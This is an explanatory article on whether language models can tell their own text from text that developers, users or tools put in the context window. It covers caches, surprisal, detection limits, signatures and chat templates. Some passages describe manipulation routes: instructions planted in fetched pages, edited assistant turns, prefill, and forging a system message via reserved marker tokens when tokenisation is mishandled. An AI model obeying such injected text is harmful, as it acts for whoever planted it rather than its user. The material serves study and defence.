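# Can a language model know who produced the text in its context window?

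## What does a language model receive, and what could "who produced this" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In a conversation, the model works from a single text that contains its own earlier replies, the user's messages, the developer's instructions and any documents the application has fetched. Researchers now run experiments to study how much a model can find out about the source of each part. This matters in practice because a model that mistakes text from a fetched web page for a message from its user may follow instructions planted in the page. It may also defend someone else's sentence if it mistakes the sentence for its own.

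Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant how to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. The model replies, "Lower the egg into boiling water. Take it out after six minutes. Cool it under the tap." The application stores this reply. Before the user writes again, the developer replaces the middle sentence in the stored copy with "Leave it for eleven minutes." The user reads the altered reply and asks, "Why that long?" Could the model notice that it didn't write the sentence it is being asked to explain?

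The developer needs no special access to do this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the service by default keeps no memory between requests, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation each time. The guide adds that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) compares the text the model receives to a theatre script with tags that show who is speaking. Those tags, the role labels, mark the eleven-minute sentence as the assistant's, just as they marked the sentence it replaced.

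### From text to prediction

Before the model can process the script, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, which would make the developer's sentence about eight tokens long. A model's context window is the sequence of tokens it can read when it predicts the next one. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the response as part of the window, so each word the model writes becomes more text for it to read.

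Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. To produce text, the software draws one token at random from the model's prediction, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence to predict the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches its maximum length.

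The model makes predictions about supplied text as well. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out in an article on chatbots that a model estimates the next word at every point in the script, starting with the first word of the developer's instructions, even when the estimate isn't used. So the model also predicts what follows "Leave it for", although the developer has already typed the next words.

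Each prediction comes out of a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, the token's activations, and researchers who want to find out what a model has registered about a text look for it there. Most of the computation handles each token separately. The exception is attention, the step that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the activations at position $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying the activations with a matrix learned in training. It then compares the query with the keys up to that position and mixes the values accordingly:

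$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much token $j$'s value contributes to the output $o_i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The word "eleven" can influence the model's answer to "Why that long?" through these weights.

Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in the KV cache. Kwon and colleagues note that a token's entry depends on all the tokens before it. In the egg conversation, the entries for "Cool it under the tap" after the edit therefore differ from those the model computed while writing that sentence, although the words are the same. The entries are large, about 800 kilobytes per token for OPT-13B (an openly released model with 13 billion parameters), but none of that space is reserved for recording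 who wrote the token.

(A warning about vocabulary. Engineers call the phase in which a model reads a supplied text and fills the cache "prefilling", as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does. In the research on sources a prefill is something else, namely text that someone other than the running model has placed in the assistant's turn.)

### Surprise and entropy

The model assigns a probability to each token before reading it. The token's surprise measures how unexpected it was, and is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

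Entropy is the surprise the model expects at the next token, averaged over its own predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, a study of how models react to their own text, compute it as

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Suppose that after "Leave it for" the model gives "six" a probability of 0.5, "seven" 0.3, "five" 0.19 and "eleven" 0.01. The entropy is then 1.07 nats. Had the software drawn the word from exactly this distribution, the surprise would average 1.07 nats over many draws, since each word would turn up as often as the model expected. "Eleven" lies about 3.5 nats above that average.

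On its own, this is only weak evidence of the edit, because the model would itself write "eleven" about once in a hundred draws. If the developer had typed "seven", the surprise would have been an unremarkable 1.2 nats.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles, code and web pages, and produces a base model. Asvin G. and Lindsey observe that the model never encounters the consequences of its own output during this stage, so it gains nothing by recognising its own text.

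Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through a mix of methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on selected example replies. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies itself, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

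These methods differ in whose text the model learns from, and the usual terms for this are on-policy and off-policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* calls training on-policy when the samples come from the model being trained, and off-policy when the model imitates outputs from an external source. It compares the two to a beginner learning chess from the results of her own games and learning by watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions she will rarely reach.

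The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" also apply to text that a model reads after training. Text sampled from that model is on-policy, and everything else is off-policy, including the user's messages and the developer's sentence about eleven minutes. "Cool it under the tap" is harder to classify because the model sampled it as the continuation of a reply that said six minutes, and that reply no longer exists.

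Post-training also gives the model a default character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Even a base model can play this character to some extent. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant into the model's input and let it continue the next one. On this account, the Assistant is a character in the text that the model generates, so a statement that is true of the character may be false of the model. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

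### Three questions that "who produced this" runs together

If the user asks the cooking assistant "Did you write that?", the right answer depends on what the question is about.

The question may be about which speaker in the conversation the words belong to. The eleven-minute sentence belongs to the assistant, because that is its place in the script. A model that replies "the assistant" has read the script correctly, regardless of who typed the sentence.

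The question may be about authorship, meaning which model or persona the words come from. Here the answer is a human writing in the Assistant's character. The speaker and the author can also differ in ordinary products. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how a flagged request in its apps can pass to another model mid-chat. Certain biology questions can go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and some cybersecurity questions can go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The replies before and after the switch have the same speaker but come from different models.

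Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what "you" refers to in such a chat. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on the identity of AI systems, argues that the single running instance, the model and the persona are all coherent answers. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On his view, the developer's edit would alter the memory of the thing the user is talking to. Rethink Priorities doubts that a model has any obvious reason to identify with the assistant's side of a script when it also predicts the user's. Asvin G. and Lindsey offer a possible reason, which is that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's outputs and so no longer treats the characters equally.

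Lastly, the question may be about an event, namely whether this model sampled these tokens in this conversation. It did not sample the eleven-minute sentence. "This model" has to mean the same trained weights rather than the same machine, because services spread requests over many servers and, as Rethink Priorities explains, two replies in one chat may come from different hardware. Even when the model sampled a reply, something else may have selected it, since a program can request several replies to one prompt and choose which one to keep.

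Provenance here means a token's causal history, that is, which process put it in the context. A few cases show how much the three answers can differ.

| Text in the context window | Which speaker? | Which author? | Did this model sample it in this conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower the egg into boiling water" | assistant | this model, as the Assistant | yes |
| "Leave it for eleven minutes" | assistant | the developer, as the Assistant | no |
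| A reply from before a switch of models | assistant | another model, as the Assistant | no |
| A recipe this model wrote last week, pasted in by the user | user | this model, as the Assistant | no |
| "Why that long?" | user | the user | no |

The pasted recipe is the case most likely to confuse experimenters. A model that says "I wrote this" identifies the author correctly but not the event, so whether a researcher should score the answer as correct depends on which of the two the test was meant to measure.

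### What it would take to know

In the weakest sense of "know", a model knows the source of a text if some internal state varies with the source. The surprise at "eleven" would qualify if surprise tended to be higher on inserted sentences than on the model's own. A researcher can check this by comparing activations or output probabilities on the two kinds of text, without asking the model anything. But such a state may also rise with misprints and rare names, in which case it varies with the source only because inserted text happens to be unusual.

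A more demanding sense requires the model to report correctly, when asked, whether it wrote a sentence. For the eleven-minute sentence, the correct answer is that it did not. One such answer is weak evidence, because a model that always denied authorship would also be right about this sentence, so the test has to include sentences the model did write.

Even a consistently correct report may rest on poor evidence, or on evidence about something else. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, asked models to tell words they had generated from words they had been shown. Every model identified its own words with 100% accuracy. The paper attributes this to simple retrieval, because the generated word was still in the context window when the question came and the model did not need to infer its source. Accuracy on the words shown to the models varied widely, and one small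 model, Gemma3:12b, fell to 47.9%, about chance, in one version of the task. The same model's predicted accuracy was 90.9% when the analysis excluded trials in which it had misread the word, so much of its failure had little to do with identifying sources.

In the strongest sense of "know", the model's report must be correct because it depends on something that tracks the source. Suppose the cooking assistant answers, "I would not have said eleven minutes; someone has changed my reply." It may have inferred this from the fact that eleven minutes makes a hard yolk. Anyone with a cookbook could make the same inference, and it would be wrong whenever the model had made the mistake itself. If the answer depended instead on the low probability the model had given to "eleven", it would rest on evidence that a reader with only the transcript doesn't have, though this evidence is fallible too.

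A model can also have an informative internal state that its report does not use. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. Its output probabilities varied with how surprising the incoming text was, but it used a different mechanism to judge explicitly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. So even if a model's internal states distinguish its own text from other text, its answer to "Did you write that?" may not draw on them.

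## Does producing a token leave a trace that reading it does not?

In an ordinary transformer, producing a token leaves the model in the same state as reading it, apart from tiny rounding errors that have little to do with authorship. Suppose the developer deletes "Take it out after six minutes" from the stored reply and then types the same words back in. If the two versions left the model in different states, it might be able to tell the words it sampled from the words the developer typed.

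### Why generated and pasted text lead to the same state

To produce a token, the network calculates a probability for each possible next token. After "Take it out after", it might give "six" a probability of 0.5 and "seven" 0.3. Software outside the network then uses a random number to pick one token and passes back only that token's identity, without the random number, the token's probability, or the likely alternatives.

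The network then looks up a fixed list of numbers for "six" and computes the activations at the new position. The computation uses that list, the token's position, and the keys and values of the earlier tokens. But the network computed those keys and values in the same way, from the tokens before them. Following the chain back to the start of the conversation leaves only the tokens and the weights:

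$$s_n = F_\theta(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is everything the network has computed by position $n$ (including the KV cache), $\theta$ is the weights, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens, including role labels. The formula has no term for who supplied a token. If the developer's retyped sentence has the same tokens and role labels as the original, the model ends up in the same state it would have reached without the edit.

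Its predictions match too, because the model also predicts text it is only reading. It gives the developer's "six" the same 0.5 probability it gave its own.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the step about the cache in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token to which every layer adds its result, and keys and values are fixed functions of it. The team discarded the stored keys and values, recomputed them, and got bit-identical numbers in layers with full attention. They also generated 30 tokens with and without a cache, always taking the most likely token, and each of the six models they tried produced the same text both ways. The models had only 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the result follows from the architecture and should not depend on size. The exception was layers that attend only to a sliding window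 of recent tokens, where the keys also depend on a token's position in the window, though not on who produced it.

Having the same tokens is a stricter condition than having the same words. A model can produce "boiling" as two tokens, "boil" and "ing", while the software that splits a typed message into tokens might store the word as one. The two versions would then lead to different states, even though they would look identical in the transcript.

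### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The software writes a reply one token at a time but reads pasted text in large chunks, and these two procedures may add numbers in different orders. For example, if the software sums over earlier tokens in blocks of 32, a fresh text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the software handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. This different grouping may change the last digits of the result even though the tokens are the same.

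Such differences can change a model's output. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that the software always took the most likely token. The team got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". They differed because the order of addition changed with the number of other requests on the server. When the team switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical, so these differences came from the software, not from the transformer itself.

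Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that, at 16-bit precision, generation with a cache and generation without one gave different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the 30 matching tokens that Qasim and colleagues found in every model, or with 102 identical tokens across 1,000 answers. In a smaller controlled comparison, Chodavarapu and Xu found that about 1% of tokens changed at 16-bit precision and none at 32-bit precision. This result fits the other evidence better and again points to the arithmetic as the cause.

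None of these teams tested whether a model could use rounding errors to detect its own text, and there are reasons to doubt that it could. A useful clue would have to vary more with authorship than with anything else, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding also varies with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. The application also resends the transcript with every request. Unless the service has kept the old cache, the model's own sentences arrive as text to read, and the software splits them into tokens and processes them just as it does the developer's. Any difference in rounding or in token boundaries may have disappeared by the time the user asks "Why that long?"

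### Does the cache connect the model to its earlier thinking?

Another objection is that if a model can read its earlier computation, it seems to have a connection to text it wrote that it lacks to text it was only shown. When the model answers "Why that long?", it attends to cached keys and values from earlier positions. These carry much more than the words, and can hold intermediate results such as a plan for the rest of the reply. Janus, a writer on language models, explains this flow of information through transformers in a post, and *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes an experiment whose materials include a summary of that post.

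The premise is right, and a transformer can use more from its past than the words. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because if we delete every stored key and value and run the model over the transcript, it computes the same entries again, including the plans. It also computes such entries for the developer's sentence about eleven minutes. So the cache records what this model computes when it processes these tokens, and every sentence in the context window has such a record.

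When a conversation passes from one model to another halfway through, the second model cannot use the first model's cache because the two have different weights. It computes its own cache from the transcript, and anything the first model computed but did not write down is lost. But nothing in the new cache marks the handover, because the cache would be the same if the second model had written the earlier replies itself, token for token.

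In practice, a model would probably not have written someone else's text token for token, so the wording gives it evidence about who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a post-trained model conversations in a fixed chat format and varied only whether the assistant's turns were its own or came from a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The post-trained model's internal representations of surprise and entropy pointed in nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. The format and weights were the same, so by the equivalence argument this difference must come from the wording.

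### What it means that hidden states preserve the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) may seem to contradict this. It proves that different texts almost always lead to different states. "Injective" means that no two inputs share an output. In the theorem, the inputs are token sequences up to the maximum length, and the output is the final list of activations at the last token.

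The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. For standard transformers this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a line has no area. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. Weights drawn at random before training will therefore also give them different states with probability one. The last step shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move a region of weights with volume into a set without any.

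The guarantee needs smooth components and can fail if engineers round the weights coarsely or if two tokens have identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state. They built an algorithm that recovers the text from the activations. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

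*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that many parts of a transformer are not injective, and that a search over arbitrary numerical inputs can find one that matches the model's output but is quite unlike the original text. Nikolaou and colleagues' result depends on restricting the inputs to sequences of real tokens.

Some process, such as sampling or typing, produces a token sequence, and the model computes a state from that sequence. The theorem covers only the second step. It guarantees that changing "six" to "eleven" changes the state, but replacing a sampled "six" with a typed "six" leaves the token sequence the same, so the theorem gives no way to tell the two cases apart. It also doesn't guarantee that a difference in state will affect what the model says, since even a tiny difference satisfies it.

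### Evidence from the words themselves

So to tell its own text from someone else's, the model must rely on the words and their context. It has an advantage over most readers because it has computed how likely it was to write each word.

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ the distribution of some other author. Since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two explanations is a sum:

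$$\Lambda = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{mine})}{P(x \mid \text{other author})} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Each term in $\Lambda$ is the token's surprisal under the other author minus its surprisal under the model. By Bayes' rule, reading the text multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by $e^{\Lambda}$.

When the text is the model's own, the terms are positive on average. Suppose the average is 0.05 nats per token. After 10 tokens $\Lambda$ is about 0.5, and $e^{0.5}$ gives odds of about 1.6 to 1. After 60 tokens $\Lambda$ is about 3 and the odds are about 20 to 1. Individual texts will scatter around these typical values, and some of the model's own sentences will lower $\Lambda$. These odds also assume that the model started at even odds. If it had reason to think that only one reply in ten was its own, 60 tokens would bring the odds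 to about 2.2 to 1.

The model computes only the $p$ half of this sum. It must estimate $q$, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. In the earlier example, the model gave "eleven" a probability of 0.01. If the likely alternative is a developer who wants a hard yolk and would write "eleven" half the time, the word favours the developer by 50 to 1. If the alternative is a second chatbot that also gives "eleven" a probability of 0.01, the word is not evidence for either source, despite its low probability.

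Even $p$ is less certain than it seems, because the software may not sample directly from the network's probabilities. In nucleus sampling, a common method, the software keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. With a total of 0.9, it would keep "six", "seven" and "five" and could never pick "eleven". If "eleven" appeared, someone must have edited the reply. But the context window doesn't normally include the sampling setting, so the model would have to guess that as well.

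### A ceiling on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used two quantities to derive a limit on how well a perfect reasoner could do with this evidence.

The first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), describes the detector, which gives higher scores to texts more likely to come from the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text by the model scores higher than a randomly chosen text by the other author, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

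The second, total variation distance or TV, describes the two authors. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of texts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \max_{A}\,\big|\,p(A) - q(A)\,\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\big|\,p(x) - q(x)\,\big|$$

Here $A$ ranges over sets of whole texts, and $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of a whole text $x$. If the two authors write every text equally often, TV is 0. If they never write the same text, it is 1. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that every detector satisfies

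$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the best possible detector would rank a random pair correctly about two times in three. To catch 90% of one author's texts while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the other's, a detector needs a much larger TV, at least 0.89.

The theorem was written with outside detectors in mind, such as software that checks student essays. It applies to the model as well. When the model answers "Did you write that?", its answer depends on its state, and its state depends on the tokens. The answer is therefore a function of the text, possibly with some randomness from sampling, and the theorem covers every such function. Knowing $p$ exactly may bring the model closer to the ceiling than an outsider, but it does not raise the ceiling. (Both distributions should be taken given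 the conversation so far, because the model can read that too.)

When two authors write very differently, the ceiling is high and a simple method can come near it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) asked four models to summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences and compared the results with the BBC's own summaries. As a baseline, they scored each summary by its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise. With the article and instructions in context, this score had an AUROC between 0.97 and nearly 1. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.99, which by the formula above requires a TV of at least 0.86.

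Without the article, perplexity did no better than chance for the three Llama models, scoring about 0.5. For Ministral-3-8B it fell to 0.32, because the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own, possibly because they were in its training data. A classifier that Ardoin and colleagues trained on the models' activations still scored at least 0.98 without the article, so the activations held more usable evidence than perplexity did. But all the other texts in this test were written by human journalists, so a classifier that could only tell machine prose from human prose would have done just as well. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model's activations distinguish its own writing from other machine writing.

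### Short replies, imitations and copies

Authors have little room to differ in very short replies. If the model would answer a yes-or-no question with "Yes" 98% of the time and the developer would do so 90% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between their answers is 0.08, and the AUROC for telling them apart cannot exceed 0.58.

More text makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) disputes the pessimistic reading of the bound, arguing that the TV between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples from one source accumulate. But the extra text has to come from the author in question. A longer conversation around the developer's edit may show the model more of its own style, but it doesn't lengthen the edit. The edit is about eight tokens long, and at 0.05 nats per token that gives odds of only 1.5 to 1.

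Good imitation also lowers the ceiling, by bringing $q$ closer to $p$. Sadasivan and colleagues expected this to happen as language models improved, and the distance they estimated between GPT-2's output and human web text was smaller for larger versions of the model. But GPT-2 was trained only to predict such text. Post-training gives an assistant habits of its own, so a better model need not be closer to a human writer. A related model, or the same model run by someone else, may be harder to detect than a human imitator. If the developer asks another copy of the cooking model to continue the reply from the same context and settings, and pastes in the result, then $p$ and $q$ are equal, every term in the sum is zero, and the ceiling is 0.5.

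If the developer deletes the six-minute sentence and types it back exactly, the model has the same tokens and the same state as before. When this is as likely as no edit at all, the model can only guess whether the sentence was retyped, however capable it is, unless something else in the conversation reveals the edit.

### Leaving a trace on purpose

An engineer who wants generated text to be recognisable can change how the model generates it. Ardoin and colleagues did this with what they call a signature. They took a random list of numbers, $v$, set 99.7% of its entries to zero, and added a multiple of it to the activations at a middle layer every time the model generated a token:

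$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = 5$$

This slightly changes the model's word choices, but the team could not spot the change by reading. When an unaltered copy of the model later reads the text, its activations at that layer shift slightly towards $v$.

To test whether they could recover the signature, they gave two copies of a model different random vectors, had both answer the same 1,000 prompts, and trained a small neural network to tell from the activations which copy had written a text. The network classified each token separately, and a majority vote decided the result for the whole text. With Llama-3.1-8B it identified the right copy for 99.1% of texts, and the team reports over 98% accuracy in several settings. Smaller models did worse. For Llama-3.2-1B the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 84 to 85%. The team also identified 84.6% of texts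 correctly without training a classifier, by checking which of the two vectors the activations resembled more. This suggests that the vector itself leaves an imprint on the words.

Whoever checks a text needs access to the model's activations and to either the secret vectors or labelled examples from each copy. When a paraphrasing program reworded the texts, the trained network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3%. Recognition fell to chance when the text came from a model with a different architecture. Anyone who learned the vector and the layer could forge the signature. A separate classifier did the recognising, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could report a signature in its own context.

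Signatures are consistent with the equivalence argument. The vector changes which words the model tends to choose, so it increases the distance between one copy's texts and another's, and the classifier detects that difference when an unaltered model reads the text. The one exception is the KV cache, which depends on the vector as well as on the tokens and weights while the vector is active. A service that kept this cache would have information that replaying the text without the vector would not rebuild, but Ardoin and colleagues did not use it. Their signature is in the words themselves, so a user who copied a signed recipe into a new conversation would copy the signature too. The signature can help show which copy of a model wrote the recipe, but not whether that copy wrote it in the present conversation.

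## How does an application mark who is speaking?

Applications mark the speaker by adding tokens around each message, and the model reads these tokens along with the text. The egg conversation reaches the service as a list of messages, each with text and a role such as "user" or "assistant". Software then uses a rule called a chat template to turn this list into one token sequence, with each message's role labeled.

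### From a list of messages to one sequence

OpenAI has published the template, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. In the simplest example in its guide, a user asks, "What is 2 + 2?" The software writes a token that opens a message, the word "user", a token that ends the header, the question, and a token that closes the message. Then it opens a second message, writes "assistant" and stops. The model continues from there, so whatever it writes carries the assistant's label.

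In the guide's sample output the model produces 36 tokens. The first few assign what follows to the "analysis" channel, a part of the assistant's role meant for reasoning that users don't see. After 18 tokens of reasoning, in which it notes that this is simple arithmetic, the model closes the message and opens another one for the user:

| Token number | What it stands for | Reserved? |
|---|---|---|
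| 200006 | a message begins | yes |
| 173781 | "assistant" | no |
| 200005 | the name of a channel follows | yes |
| 17196 | "final" | no |
| 200008 | the header ends and the text begins | yes |
| 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13 | "2 + 2 = 4." | no |
| 200002 | the reply is finished | yes |

The word "assistant" is an ordinary token that a user could type. It works as a label only because it follows the token that opens a message. That opening token is reserved, so typed text should never produce it. Programmers write it as a short string of punctuation and letters. If a user types the same string, the software should split it into ordinary tokens that don't open a message. Otherwise, a user could close their own message early and type a complete system message after it. Nothing in the sequence would distinguish that message from one the developer sent, because the model would receive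 the same tokens in both cases.

The protection depends on the software that applies it. If a developer pastes the user's text into the template and then converts the whole string to tokens, markers that the user typed may become real ones. OpenAI recommends that developers leave this step to its library.

Many open models, particularly the Qwen family, use an older format called ChatML. According to the blog post *ChatML vs Harmony*, ChatML has one reserved token to open a message and another to close it, and its roles are system, user and assistant. It has no channels, so reasoning goes between a pair of tags inside the assistant's message. The arithmetic exchange would have the same words in the same order in either format, but the labels are not interchangeable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly without harmony, because the model learned what the labels mean from training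 on that format.

The last token in the table is a stop token. When the model produces it, the application stops generating text, although the network could go on predicting tokens, as it can after any token. Harmony has a second stop token, which the model produces to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. The application runs the program, adds the result to the sequence under the tool's name, and starts the model again. If the application misses a stop token, or the model fails to produce one, the model may go on to write the user's next turn.

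### What the model gets back

If the user then asks, "What about 9 / 2?", the application sends the conversation again. OpenAI tells developers to first delete the reasoning message and replace the token for "the reply is finished" with the ordinary closing token. Of the 36 tokens it produced, the model receives only the eight in the answer and a few labels.

Even when nobody has tampered with the conversation, the model usually isn't in the same state as when it wrote its reply, because the application has removed half the tokens. If the user asks the cooking assistant why it chose six minutes, the reasoning behind that choice may be gone. The model then has to work out an explanation from the finished reply, much as another reader would.

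OpenAI makes an exception for tools. A model may call a tool in the middle of its reasoning, and it needs the reasoning that led to the call to interpret the result, so the application sends that reasoning back. Anthropic's 2025 documentation similarly required developers to return reasoning only when they combined it with tools. For its newer models, Anthropic asks developers to send the reasoning back on every turn.

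Instructions can also disappear from the context window. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a system message that lasts for a single turn. In its example, the message tells Claude to keep a status update under 50 words because the reader is on call. After the user writes again, the message stays in the application's list, but the software leaves it out of what the model reads. Claude may later see its own oddly short reply with no sign of why it was short. By contrast, when Anthropic's service clears old tool results to save space, it replaces them with placeholder text so that Claude can tell something is missing.

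### A label is a claim by the application

None of these formats checks whether a label names the text's real author. For example, OpenAI's sample code builds a conversation about the weather in Tokyo that includes a message in the analysis channel, where the assistant reasons that it needs the weather tool. A programmer typed that reasoning into the code, but the library labels it the same way it would label reasoning from the model.

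*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a role as information about who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to write next. On this reading, the assistant's label marks text as the model's own output, which the model should trust and continue. The label is wrong for "Leave it for eleven minutes", because the model did not write that sentence.

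Developers often have harmless reasons to write the assistant's turns themselves. They may want to show the model a few sample answers in the style they prefer, or to import a conversation from another system. Anthropic's documentation mentions both uses.

With prefill, the developer writes the beginning of the model's reply. The software puts the developer's words at the start of the assistant's message and leaves the message open, so the model has to continue from there. In an example that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The developer's text says that an AI assistant has no favourite colour but would pick green if it had to, and it breaks off at "because", so Claude has to give reasons for a choice that the developer made. Anthropic recommended prefill for skipping introductions, forcing formats such as JSON, and keeping a character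 consistent in role play.

Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from its newer models. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the forum of the data company Databricks, cormierjohn reported that a request to Claude Opus 4.7 ending with an assistant message returned an error saying that the conversation "must end with a user message". Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same restriction, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that it still applies and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

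The restriction covers only the last message in the list. A developer can still write earlier assistant messages, which is enough to make the edit to the egg recipe. A company also can't withdraw prefill from a model that people run themselves. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss, for example, can build the token sequence by hand and end it wherever they like.

### Who writes in the user's slot?

The user's label is no more reliable as a guide to authorship. When Claude calls a tool, the application returns the result inside a user message. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to how Claude reasons before answering, treats the call, the result and the final answer as one assistant turn, although the result arrives under the user's role. Harmony avoids this by giving tools their own role.

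In sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, a developer examined 17,305 events with the user's role in logs of 88 threads from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By the developer's count, 86.7% of these events were not plausibly typed by a person. Tool results alone made up 86.4%, and a few events contained automatic reminders or templates that Claude Code had inserted.

This is one person's data, and the share depends on how heavily that person uses tools. The filter was also crude because it only searched for telltale strings. sg4tech notes that some events containing a reminder also contain words the user typed. Nearly all the flagged events were tool results. Of the other 2,345 events, the filter flagged only 49. Tool results are also the easiest to separate from the user's words, because each one has its own type in Anthropic's message list, which the software that builds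 the prompt can use. The logs show only what the application recorded under "user", not whether Claude mistook any of it for the user's words.

Reminders are harder to separate from the user's own text. Anthropic reports that applications commonly add a line after each batch of tool results, such as a reminder that Claude hasn't updated the user in a while, and delete it before the next request. If the line goes into the user's message as plain text, only its wording suggests that the user didn't write it. Anthropic now recommends using the one-turn system message for these reminders.

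When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic recommends summarising it and starting again with a single user message that contains the summary and the next instruction. If Claude wrote the summary, the message is labelled as the user's but contains Claude's words followed by the user's own.

### What the service can check

A service can keep records that the model never sees. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer in blocks, each with a signature that is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable part of a block is often empty and otherwise holds only a summary written by a different model. When the developer returns the block, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature, puts the original reasoning into the prompt, and ignores anything the developer typed in the readable part. The developer of the cooking assistant can therefore change Claude's replies to the user but can't change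 its reasoning in the same way.

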